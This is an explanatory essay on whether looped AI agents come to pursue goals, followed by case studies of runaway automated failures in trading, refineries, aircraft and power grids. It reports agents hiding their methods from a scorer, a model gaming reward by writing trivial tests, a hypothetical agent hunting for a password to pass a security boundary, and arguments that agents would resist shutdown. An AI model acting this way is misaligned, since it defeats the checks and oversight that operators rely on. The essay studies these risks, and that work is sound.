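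Newport also gives little weight to the agents' written reasoning, because models sometimes invent their reasons and can imitate science fiction about AI. That is a good reason not to infer motives from it, but the messages affected what happened whether or not they were sincere, because other agents read and acted on them. Another commenter defended describing the agents as having goals, arguing that it yields testable predictions. One such prediction is that the agents would have made less effort to hide how they got their answers if they had not expected the scorer to check.

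In *Going rogue* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström accepts that the agents were still pursuing the objective OpenAI had given them, but doesn't find this reassuring. He compares the agents to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that causes a catastrophe by single-mindedly pursuing the goal its makers gave it. The journalist Casey Newton argues in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* (2026) that a company can be fully responsible for what its models do and still not have them fully under control.

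Newport's proposal on liability would make sense under either explanation, but the choice of safeguards depends on which is right. If an agent's bad actions are random errors, a filter that stops 99% of them prevents about 99% of the harm. But an agent that keeps trying different ways to score will tend to find the ones the filter misses.

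## The case that a looped model comes to pursue goals

An agent that keeps trying different ways to score behaves as if it wants the score. Some writers expect this of any system that can finish long tasks. They think a loop does more than amplify a model's errors, because the qualities that let an agent finish a long task also make it steer towards an outcome and work around obstacles.

### Long tasks and obstacles

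Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute, which Karnofsky criticised), made this argument in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). At the time, some people were reassured that language models seemed to want so little. Soares answered that the models were also bad at long tasks, such as large engineering projects, and that this weakness and their apparent lack of wants were aspects of the same thing.

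Soares uses "want" in a behaviourist sense. A system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever is going on inside it. People wouldn't say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but they might say it of one that spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and loaded itself with apples. A chess program wants checkmate in this sense, because it reaches checkmate however its opponent moves.

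The argument has four steps:

1. A long task in the real world runs into obstacles that nobody foresaw.
2. No plan written in advance can cover them all, so the system has to notice each obstacle, find a way past it and return to its target.
3. A system that wandered off towards a new target at each obstacle would rarely finish.
4. Selection for finishing, whether by training or by developers keeping the versions that work, therefore favours systems that persist.

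Selection favors persistent agents more strongly when tasks are longer. Suppose one version of an agent gives up at 10% of obstacles and another at 1%. On a task with one obstacle, they finish 90% and 99% of the time, so selection barely favors the second. On a task with thirty obstacles, the first finishes about 4% of the time and the second about 74%.

A little evidence links persistence to success on long tasks. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* proposes that persistence, dexterity and adaptability underlie this success, and tests agents on small exercises for each. Scores on a simple adaptability exercise correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software. The result is preliminary, and better models may simply do better at both.

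Soares adds two claims. The first is that an agent may end up pursuing a different target from the one its developers trained it on, though he acknowledges giving even less argument for this. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people came to want good meals and admiring friends, and then invented birth control. The second claim, which he infers from the first, is that a system that is good at removing obstacles and has the wrong target will treat a person trying to shut it down as another obstacle.

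The second claim doesn't follow from the four steps. They show that a successful agent gets past obstacles in its work, but a system can keep trying to get around a broken network connection and still stop when someone tells it to. A reviewer of the essay similarly suggested that an AI could want both to finish a task and to act with integrity, with the second taking priority when they conflict. Whether training produces that combination is an empirical question.

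### A scaffold that steers with a model that has no goals

As applied to autonomous loops, the argument doesn't require the model to have goals. A model might suggest ways to achieve X when someone asks about X, and ways to achieve Y when someone asks about Y, with no preference between them. Its replies would show no goals of its own. A scaffold could then prompt it on every turn for what should happen next, given the same target and what has happened so far.

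Suppose the target is to make a program's tests pass by morning. The tests need a missing piece of software, so the model suggests downloading it. A firewall blocks the download, so the model suggests copying the software from another machine. That machine requires a password, so the model suggests searching the configuration files for one. Each suggestion is a sensible answer to its prompt, but an observer who saw only the actions would see a system working around one obstacle after another, the last of which is a security boundary.

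In this example, the scaffold's record holds the target, and the model supplies the skill at getting round obstacles. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) likewise treats an agent's behaviour as a joint product of model and scaffold. The agent chooses how to reach the target but not the target itself. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) calls this functional agency and treats it as a matter of degree.

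Critics of Soares's essay objected that this kind of wanting is not the dangerous kind. If the target is in the prompt, people can change what the agent wants by changing the prompt. Arguments about dangerous AI depend on wants that people cannot control or test for, and the critics thought Soares had switched from one meaning of "want" to the other. Their objection is close to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument from readable goals, and it is a good reply to the claim about shutdown.

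This reply is weaker against the password example. Somebody chose that target, could read it and could have changed it, but the agent still looked for a way through a security boundary. The target included no limits on how the agent could reach it, and nobody was awake to edit it. One critic also conceded that the reply would fail if most of an agent's ability came to depend on reinforcement learning, because developers would no longer have built the goal-seeking part by hand.

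### Goals that last as long as the task

John McCone (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in *The Prompt Tornado* by considering when a language model has a goal. It has one only from the time a prompt arrives until its output is complete. So a perfectly obedient AI that receives an order will, for practical purposes, have a goal of its own until it has carried the order out. These goal-driven periods lengthen as people hand over longer tasks.

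In an autonomous loop, the scaffold gives the agent its goal again at every call, so the agent keeps pursuing that goal until a stopping condition ends the loop.

Some arrangements have no such condition. McCone describes four models in a ring, where each model's output prompts the next and the fourth prompts the first. Each model runs only when prompted, but the ring may never stop. An organisation could build such a ring by accident. If a clerk passes messages between several automated systems, replacing the clerk with another model closes the ring.

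McCone then imagines many rings that share members. If several agents need the same busy agent, each can get more of its attention by prompting it more often. The others respond in kind, and message traffic keeps growing because its loop gain has passed 1. In the essay's disaster story, one robot tells another to do everything in its power to get a wineglass thrown out of a window. The second robot stabs the glass's owner in the throat because the owner was about to countermand the order. It has no lasting aim of its own and is only acting on a strongly worded prompt.

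This thought experiment assumes robots with no other constraints on what they will do. Its useful point is that each model, if tested separately, would return to rest every time.

### What training on whole tasks rewards

So far the model has had no goals. Training on long tasks could change that, because it changes which behaviour earns a reward.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, set out the difference in mathematical terms. In the older method, training on human preferences, the model receives a prompt and gives one reply, the reply earns a score r(a), and the episode ends. Training maximises the expected value of that one score. In agentic reinforcement learning, the model acts over many steps, and training maximises the expected value of

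R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … ,

where Rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An action can now pay off through what it makes possible twenty steps later.

*TRACE* (2026) explains that an automatic check usually runs after the whole attempt is over, so the only reward often comes at the end. One common method compares several attempts at the same task. *Contextual Credit Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that this method gives every action in an attempt the same credit. Suppose three of eight attempts pass, and each pass earns 1 and each failure 0. Subtracting the average reward of 0.375 gives every action in a passing attempt a credit of 0.625 and every action in a failing one −0.375, before any rescaling. If a passing attempt included a search for somebody's password, training encourages the search as much as it encourages the good code.

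Researchers are trying to assign credit to smaller parts of an attempt, mainly to save computing and make training more stable. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents on predictions of the final reward made partway through an attempt. This slightly beat a method that ran every attempt to the end, and used 52.7% fewer tokens (the units of text that models process). But training on these predictions still favours whatever leads to the final reward. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) argues that rewarding only the outcome can be enough for long tasks if the model explores more and is allowed more turns, so outcome-only rewards may well remain common.

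The clearest evidence that the length of the rewarded period matters comes from *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper in which a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The tests earned a reward for being correct, but not for being thorough. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made it easy to write code that passed. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back.

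Farquhar and colleagues then trained the model on each step separately, adding an overseer's judgement of how useful the step would be later. The model no longer gained by making its next step easier. It scored lower on the measured reward but much better on the held-back tests. They also proved that, in their formal model, ordinary training gives an agent an incentive to control all the later states of its task, and that their method removes it.

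Training can reward a behavior without giving the model a corresponding goal. The experiment with tests had only two steps, and a model might learn a narrow habit from it instead of a general tendency to push past obstacles. An agent trained with the method also will not discover good strategies that its overseer fails to appreciate, so Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025. Still, the experiment undermines the reassurance that language models have no incentive to learn to set up their own later success. That was true when they were trained one answer at a time, but training on whole tasks creates this incentive.

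### Whether "goal" is more than a summary

A sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that it shows anything about goals. On this view, "the agent wants the tests to pass" is only shorthand for "the agent did several things that led towards passing tests".

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that any measurement of it only shows how well a formal model fits the system. They discuss a mouse that moves towards cheese. Its goal might be this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger, and its movements in one maze fit all three.

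The usual account of when a system has a goal comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may attribute a goal to a system when doing so helps predict what it will do. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on this by measuring how much better than chance one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal with some level of skill. If a mouse is equally likely to find cheese on the left or the right, it scores 0.69 if it always goes towards the cheese, 0.19 if it does so 80% of the time, and 0 if it moves at random. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its choices are just as predictable.

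Obstacles are a good way to test predictions based on an agent's apparent goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, move through a grid towards a goal square. In one version, a locked door blocked the way and the agent had to fetch a key first. It succeeded in all 100 attempts, as we would expect if it wanted to reach the square. When the researchers removed the door, leaving the key useless, the agent still picked it up in 17% of attempts. We wouldn't expect that from the goal alone, so an account of the agent also needs to include its habits.

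Weak persistence can show up in the same way. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) measured how fully models use their skills by comparing their results on a task with the results predicted from their scores on its parts. Most models did worse than predicted. For example, they could estimate a block's height well by measuring it repeatedly, but often took too few measurements when the estimate was one step in building a tower. The researchers ran these tests in March and April 2025, largely on models from 2024. Even the best public models then had a time horizon of only about an hour, so Soares would have expected the tested ones to be half-hearted, and the result doesn't settle how today's agents behave.

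Rajcic and Søgaard's problem of competing descriptions remains, and it matters for safety. "Wants to fix the program" and "wants the tests to pass" predict the same actions until the agent finds that it can edit the tests. An overseer who has picked the wrong description will then be surprised. This is a reason to test agents with obstacles where the two descriptions predict different actions, and the word "goal" is useful to the extent that it helps testers choose those obstacles.

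### Four questions that divide the three views

Older automated systems have failed in loops without a language model or anything much like a goal. People who think a prompt-driven model stays safe can treat these failures as engineering faults with known remedies. Newport and the system-safety writers can cite them as proof that a loop can do harm without goals. Soares's side can reply that the danger from agents may be greater, because a pricing rule does not look for a way around a price ceiling and an agent might.

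The views also differ on whether tests of the model alone carry over to the looped system. The first depends on their carrying over in part, because it relies on the model's understanding of ordinary instructions. On the other views, important behaviour would appear only in the running system. Soares's argument suggests that it would appear mostly after the system meets an obstacle, which a short test may not include.

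Agents' behavior when nobody is watching should help distinguish between these views. If the cause is ordinary faults, agents should repeat payments and retry actions pointlessly. If it is garbled messages, as Newport suggests, similar agents should end up doing different things. If long tasks select for persistence, agents that meet a barrier should keep finding new routes to the same outcome.

External limits may not be enough. A spending cap stops a faulty program and a confused one equally well, but it stops an agent that searches for ways past obstacles only if the agent can neither tamper with the cap nor get what it needs in a way the cap doesn't cover.

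## Flash crashes and the Knight Capital loss

Trading firms have run automated programs in closed loops for decades, and exchanges record every trade, so investigators can reconstruct a failure almost second by second. The programs in the cases below followed fixed rules and contained no language model. In 2010, programs that worked as intended caused a crash by reacting to one another. In 2012, one firm's program kept trading because its stopping condition no longer worked.

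### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell about 600 points in five minutes, bringing its loss for the day to nearly 1,000. It regained most of the 600 within twenty minutes. No economic news explained the fall. Staff of the American futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), and the stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated it together. Their September 2010 findings, available through the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, centre on the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index.

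At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or how long the sale took. Heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers, so selling a fixed share of the volume is normally a sensible way to avoid overwhelming them.

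Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell quickly and rarely hold a position for long. Within minutes they were selling what they had bought, often to each other. The price of the E-mini fell about 3% between 2:41 and 2:45. In fourteen seconds just after 2:45, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

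The selling program's rule counted all 27,000 contracts that these firms traded in fourteen seconds as volume. Because the rule let the program sell nine per cent of volume, it could sell roughly 2,400 more contracts in the next minute, although the firms had bought only about 200 more than they sold.

### The volume feedback in numbers

A simple model shows how this could speed up the sale. Suppose that other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute, and that each contract the program sells changes hands h times within a minute before it reaches a buyer who keeps it. If V is the volume in one minute, the program sells 0.09V contracts in the next, and the volume in that next minute is

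V′ = 10,000 + 0.09hV.

The loop gain is therefore 0.09h. Starting from a volume of 10,000, the model gives these results:

| Times each contract changes hands (h) | Loop gain | Program's selling rate | Time to sell 75,000 contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | settles at about 990 a minute | 76 minutes |
| 9 | 0.81 | climbs towards 4,700 a minute | 20 minutes |
| 15 | 1.35 | keeps accelerating, to over 18,000 in the seventh minute | under 8 minutes |

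The real sale took about twenty minutes, as in the middle row, but 0.81 is not a measurement because the 10,000 is invented and real volume also rose as worried investors traded. Still, the model shows that this kind of feedback can make a sale nearly four times as fast while the gain stays below 1. The equation contains no price because the program ignored price, so a falling price did nothing to slow the selling.

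More detailed simulations also support the mechanism. In *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018), whether a simulated market crashed depended sharply on the seller's share of recent volume and the interval between its orders. *Heterogenous criticality in high frequency finance* (2021) cites simulations in which prices fell much less when the order was smaller or there were fewer high-frequency traders. These results make the staff's explanation plausible but can't prove it.

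### How the fall ended

By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the E-mini market, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then paused trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to recover.

The mutual fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause, and it sold the other 40,000 afterwards, mostly into a rising market. It followed the same rule during the crash and the recovery, so the difference between them came from what the other traders were doing.

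The pause applied only to the E-mini, and the other trading loops connected to it kept running. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and were back at $39.51 by 2:50. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier.

### The dispute over the cause

The day after the staff published their findings, CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where the E-mini trades, objected to the emphasis on this one order. The 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program ran. In the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, the program accounted for less than 5% of sales.

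These figures are compatible with the staff's explanation. The program aimed for 9% of volume, so its share was bound to be close to that. Its share would drop in the worst minutes because the target was based on the previous minute's volume. If volume doubles from one minute to the next, 9% of the earlier volume is 4.5% of the new volume. The staff blamed the program for triggering sales by other traders, not for making most of the sales itself.

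Still, CME Group's figures show that the program cannot fully explain the crash. In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, wrote that "there was no one culprit" and that bad economic news from Europe had made markets nervous all day. CME Group had an interest in how the crash was explained, since the program traded on its exchange. CME Group (2015) still maintained that the futures market had not caused the crash.

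The market-data firm Nanex raised a more damaging objection, arguing that the program only posted offers and waited for buyers to accept them, which puts less pressure on prices than selling at whatever buyers will pay. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, cites later work by the economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Zhou Yueshen, who obtained the seller's trading data. Half of the seller's orders were limit orders, which set a minimum price, and half were market orders, which accept the best price available.

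Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade, and the account behind it, for the day of the crash and the three days before. They found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell, and that these firms and the other short-term intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the mutual fund was selling. Anyone who had tested a high-frequency trader's program on the previous three days would have seen much the same behaviour as in the crash and had little reason to worry.

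In 2015, the US government also blamed Navinder Sarao, a London trader. Sarao had placed large sell orders that he intended to cancel, an illegal practice called spoofing, and later pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud. In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) examined E-mini order-book data to the millisecond and concluded that his orders were very unlikely to have caused the crash. His orders were far from the current price, where an imbalance between buy and sell orders has almost no effect on later prices. The data fitted the staff's explanation better.

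Aldrich and colleagues also found that reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 were reaching traders late, and that the delay began to grow at about the time the crash started. When it reached 90 seconds, the system began to label the reports as late, and prices immediately started to recover. Traders may have withdrawn because they could not trust the prices they saw, though the delay may instead have been a symptom of the rapid trading. The labels also appeared shortly after the five-second pause, so it is hard to know how much of the recovery the pause caused.

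Yueshen offers another explanation in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*. Traders normally buy in the cheaper market and sell in the more expensive one, which lets a seller in one market reach buyers in all of them. This activity broke down shortly before the crash, and the stocks whose prices first diverged between markets were the first to crash. The mutual fund was then relying on buyers in the E-mini market alone, which cost it an estimated $98.6 million to $229.8 million extra. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive" in the paper behind this account, also titled *The Flash Crash*. Research summarised by the CFA Institute also found that the fragmentation of trading across venues helped explain the extreme price moves.

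Yueshen writes that the true cause is still not understood, but the main explanations all concern how traders, programs and markets affected one another. None of them requires the mutual fund's program to have malfunctioned.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares, lost more than $460 million because of a fault that ran for about 45 minutes. The details come from the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

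Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old router function called Power Peg counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, it moved the counting to an earlier point in the router's sequence and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would not have stopped when an order was complete, but nobody noticed because it was no longer in use.

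In July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors. The code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete the Power Peg code at the same time. But a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers, and Knight did not require a second person to check.

When the scheme opened on 1 August, seven servers handled their orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders to exchanges however many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but the router never received this information.

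The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. It made nearly 19,000 trades for each customer order, at about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing about $3.15 billion of others. Its trades also affected prices for everyone else, including in 37 stocks where Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

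Power Peg lacked feedback, so it kept repeating the same step after the record of completed trades no longer triggered a stop. This repetition could do damage without a growing response from other traders, so loop gain does not explain the failure.

### Warnings, limits and the attempted repair

Knight had a chance to find the fault before the market opened. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and reported the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The SEC concluded that including the emails in Knight's monitoring could have prevented the loss.

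Knight also had limits, but they were not connected to anything that could stop the router. The unwanted trades collected in an account with a limit of $2 million, and the final positions were more than 3,000 times that amount. Senior staff saw the account filling up at the start of trading, but it held positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the new ones had come from. Their monitoring screen did not display the limits, and it updated late when trading was heavy. Knight had an automatic limit on order prices, but it did not apply to orders received before the market opened, which included all 212.

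Knight had no procedure for such an incident, so its technology team searched for the fault while the router continued to trade. In one attempt to fix it, the team took the often sensible step of undoing the latest change, and removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. That code had kept those servers from running Power Peg, so further customer orders then activated the old function there too. The SEC found that this made the problem worse but did not estimate how much it added to the loss.

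Knight's staff were present throughout but did not stop the program in time. As in the accidents Leveson studied, they acted on a mistaken idea of the process they were trying to control. Disconnecting the router from the market would have stopped the trading even if no one understood the fault, which supports the case for external limits. The SEC wrote that Knight's technical staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect it.

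Knight also had an earlier warning about its controls. In October 2011, a trading desk mistakenly used test data to set real prices, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. The case supports the view that ordinary engineering can contain such faults, but also shows that a company can fail to use remedies that are already known.

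The failures of 2010 and 2012 call for different tests. Knight could have found its fault by giving Power Peg one order and checking that it stopped. A similar test would have found nothing wrong with the mutual fund's program, because that program did stop once it had sold its 75,000 contracts. The program also limited its selling rate to a share of market volume, but the loop itself was pushing that volume up. A fixed limit on contracts per minute, or a minimum price, would not have had this weakness.

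### Forced selling in crypto markets, October 2025

A more recent case involves perpetual futures, contracts that let people bet on a cryptocurrency's price with mostly borrowed money. In *Autodeleveraging*, Chitra (2025) gives the example of a trader who puts up $1,000 to take a $10,000 position. A 10% fall in the price would wipe out the $1,000, so the exchange's software closes the position after a 9% fall. This forced sale can push the price down further, which may trigger forced sales of other traders' positions.

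The software may not be able to sell in time. If the price drops 12% before it finds a buyer, the trader's losses are $1,200 and the account is $200 short. Exchanges keep insurance funds for such shortfalls. If these run out, the software closes the positions of profitable traders who bet the other way and uses some of their gains to cover the gap. This last resort is called auto-deleveraging.

On 10 October 2025, the US government announced large tariffs on Chinese imports and crypto prices fell sharply. Exchanges forcibly closed more than $19 billion of positions within 24 hours, the most ever in a day, according to *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026). On one exchange, Hyperliquid, auto-deleveraging closed $2.1 billion of positions in twelve minutes, by Chitra's count. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) gives a total of $2.05 billion and describes a burst of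 closures within five minutes.

The best measurement so far puts the gain of this loop much lower than 1, though it looks higher. Hyperliquid publishes every trade and identifies the forced ones. Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, used these records to estimate how much further forced selling each dollar of forced selling caused. This is how far the price moves for each dollar sold, multiplied by how many dollars of forced sales a given price move triggers.

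The result was about 0.1 to 0.2 throughout the crash. At that rate, $100 of forced selling leads to another $10 to $20, then to $1 to $4, and so on, totaling about $111 to $125. Sales setting off further sales on Hyperliquid therefore caused only a minority of the damage there. The first shock hit many positions at once, and 88% of the forced selling after the crash began took place within thirty minutes. Buyers were also withdrawing, so in the six main contracts a trade of a given size moved prices three to nine times as far as usual, on average.

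Garcia Seuma found that the exchange's backstop limited the gain by keeping more than 63% of the forced selling off the open market, where it would have pushed prices lower. But Chitra estimates that Hyperliquid's auto-deleveraging, a protection of this kind, took $45.0 million to $51.7 million more from profitable traders than it needed to cover the shortfall.

The measurement covers only Hyperliquid. If forced sales there lowered prices on another exchange, and sales on that exchange then lowered prices on Hyperliquid, the estimate would miss that wider loop. A companion paper, *Where does the criticality live?* (2026), explains that researchers cannot easily check for this because Binance, a much larger exchange, no longer publishes the detailed records of forced sales they would need.

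Even so, the case shows that losses can be very large with a gain well below 1 if the first shock is large and many systems respond to it the same way.

### AI trading agents

Financial authorities have begun to ask what would happen if language models and other learning systems made more trading decisions. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the British financial system, warned that firms using similar AI models might take similar positions and all sell at once in a crisis. The crypto crash shows how much damage simultaneous selling can do even when the feedback that follows is weak.

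The Committee also raised the possibility that a trading model with enough autonomy could learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. This did not happen in 2010 or at Knight, where the programs could not learn from a crash and their owners lost money. The warning is closer to Soares's argument about systems that steer towards an outcome. The Committee had not observed such a failure, whereas automated systems have already sold simultaneously.

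## Runaway failures in plants, aircraft, power grids and data centres

Trading failures mostly cost money, but similar loops run refineries, aircraft, power grids and data centres, where a failure can also kill people or cut off essential services. Official investigators examined three of the cases below, and the company responsible described the fourth. In each, automated equipment kept repeating an action that had stopped helping. Some of the equipment was faulty, but much of it worked as designed.

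### The Milford Haven refinery, 24 July 1994

On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed Texaco's oil refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, and operators spent about five hours trying to bring the plant back to normal. During that time, pumps kept feeding liquid hydrocarbons into a vessel that separates butane from petrol, even though its outlet valve was shut.

The operators had no reason to suspect the valve. The control system showed it as open, according to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a case summary from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator.

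A vessel like this is normally part of a benign closed loop, in which the outlet opens further when the liquid rises and the level falls again. The stuck valve broke that loop because the control system could no longer lower the level. The vessel could then overfill without a loop gain above 1. A vessel that holds 60 cubic metres, takes in one a minute and releases none will be full in an hour.

Once the vessel was full, the liquid could escape only through the pressure relief system, which led to the flare that burns off waste gas. The flare system could not handle so much liquid. A pipe broke and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which exploded. Twenty-six people had minor injuries.

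The overflow set off far too many alarms for the two operators to assess. In the last eleven minutes before the explosion, they received 275, or one every two to three seconds. If each alarm took ten seconds to read and judge, they would have needed 23 minutes even if they had split the alarms between them.

Shutting the unit down would have prevented the explosion, and HSE criticises the attempts to keep it running. HSE also notes that the control panel's graphics did not give operators the overview they needed. Comparing how much liquid entered the vessel with how much left would have revealed the blockage, whatever the valve's indicator showed. Nobody made that comparison in time, and the process continued until the explosion.

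The valve did not meet its specification, which HSE blames on inadequate maintenance of the plant and its instruments. The pumps met their specifications, and most of the alarms probably did too, since each one reported a real disturbance. The problem was that there were too many alarms in total, which testing any single alarm would not have revealed.

### The Boeing 737 MAX and Lion Air Flight 610

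Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 and crashed into the sea eleven minutes later, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, reconstructed the flight from the aircraft's recorders. Its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) describes, second by second, how an automatic function pushed the aircraft's nose down and the pilots pulled it back up.

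Boeing added a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the 737 MAX because the aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing wanted it to handle enough like the previous model that pilots would not need simulator training. MCAS lowered the nose by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up.

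MCAS reacted mainly to the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. The aircraft had a sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one per flight. On Flight 610 it used the left sensor, which an engineer had installed the day before. That sensor read about 21 degrees too high. A check after installation should have caught the error. The engineer said the check had gone well and supplied photographs of it, but KNKT found that the photographs showed a different aircraft.

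MCAS is part of a safe feedback loop when its sensor works. It lowers the nose, the angle of attack falls, and MCAS returns the stabiliser to its earlier position. On Flight 610, the left sensor's reading stayed high whatever the aircraft did. At one point in a steep descent, it read 18 degrees nose-up while the right sensor read 3 degrees nose-down.

The pilots' corrections then became part of the loop. Each pilot had switches on the control wheel that could interrupt MCAS and tilt the stabiliser back. But using them also reset MCAS after five seconds, and if the reading was still high, MCAS commanded another push.

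#### The commands in numbers

MCAS first acted less than two minutes after the aircraft left the ground. In ten seconds it moved the stabiliser from 6.1 to 3.8 degrees, on a scale of about 17 degrees where zero is fully nose-down. The crew then extended the flaps, which kept MCAS from operating, and retracted them about three minutes later.

KNKT counted at least 26 nose-down commands from MCAS and at least 34 nose-up corrections by the pilots in the remaining six and a half minutes. The nose-down commands came about every fifteen seconds and lasted from one to eight seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser about a quarter of a degree per second, so its longest commands moved it about two degrees. With the flaps up, the pilots' switches moved the stabiliser more slowly, so the pilots needed more than a second to undo each second of MCAS movement.

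The captain largely cancelled the first 21 nose-down commands from MCAS, usually returning the stabiliser to about 5 degrees. He then asked the first officer to take over. Over about the next 48 seconds, MCAS commanded nose-down movement for 23 seconds and the first officer commanded nose-up movement for only ten, which took the stabiliser from 5.4 degrees to 0.3. The first officer was pulling on the control column with a force of 93 pounds, but the aircraft was soon falling at more than 10,000 feet a minute.

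#### Why nothing stopped it

On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stops the stabiliser from moving nose-down. This cut-out works independently of the sensor, but Boeing disabled it whenever MCAS was active, because MCAS was meant to lower the nose while a pilot was pulling back.

MCAS also had a limit on how far it could move the stabiliser, which Boeing originally set at 0.6 degrees and raised in 2016 to 2.5 degrees at low speeds. But the limit applied to each command and started afresh after every reset, so two full commands could move the stabiliser five degrees if the pilots did not correct the first. When investigators tried this in a simulator, one participant called the force on the column "too heavy".

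Another safeguard was an alert meant to show when the two sensors disagreed. Because of a software error, it worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which about 20% of airlines had bought and Lion Air had not. Boeing found the error in 2017, decided it did not affect safety, and scheduled the fix for 2020.

The pilots could still have cut power to the stabiliser's motor with two switches beside the thrust levers. A different crew had done this the previous evening, on the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor, and landed safely. But their report did not mention the switches, and neither the flight manual nor the pilots' training covered MCAS. The crew of Flight 610 spent much of the flight on a checklist for unreliable airspeed, while other alerts sounded and air traffic controllers gave them new headings.

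Nothing stopped MCAS before the crash. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* describes how another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019 after an invalid reading from one sensor triggered four nose-down commands.

MCAS met its specification, responding to the faulty sensor's high reading as its designers intended. Boeing had tested the response to a single unwanted command. Its engineers and test pilots also discussed repeated commands, but judged them no worse than one because they assumed that pilots would fully correct each command before the next. The tests went up to the old limit of 0.6 degrees, not the new limit of 2.5, and left out the false alerts that a faulty sensor would produce at the same time.

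Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS command as a "major" hazard, two levels below "catastrophic". This classification did not require a detailed analysis of what could cause such a command. KNKT concluded that such an analysis could have identified MCAS's dependence on a single sensor.

### The Iberian blackout, 28 April 2025

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their electricity. Digital Substation, an electrical engineering publication, reports that Spain lost 25,638 megawatts of load and Portugal 5,900 in a cascade that lasted about 90 seconds. Restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

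The components in this loop were generators and the inverters that connect solar panels to the grid. Many disconnect automatically to prevent damage when the voltage rises too far. Each responds to the voltage at its own connection and has no information about why it is high.

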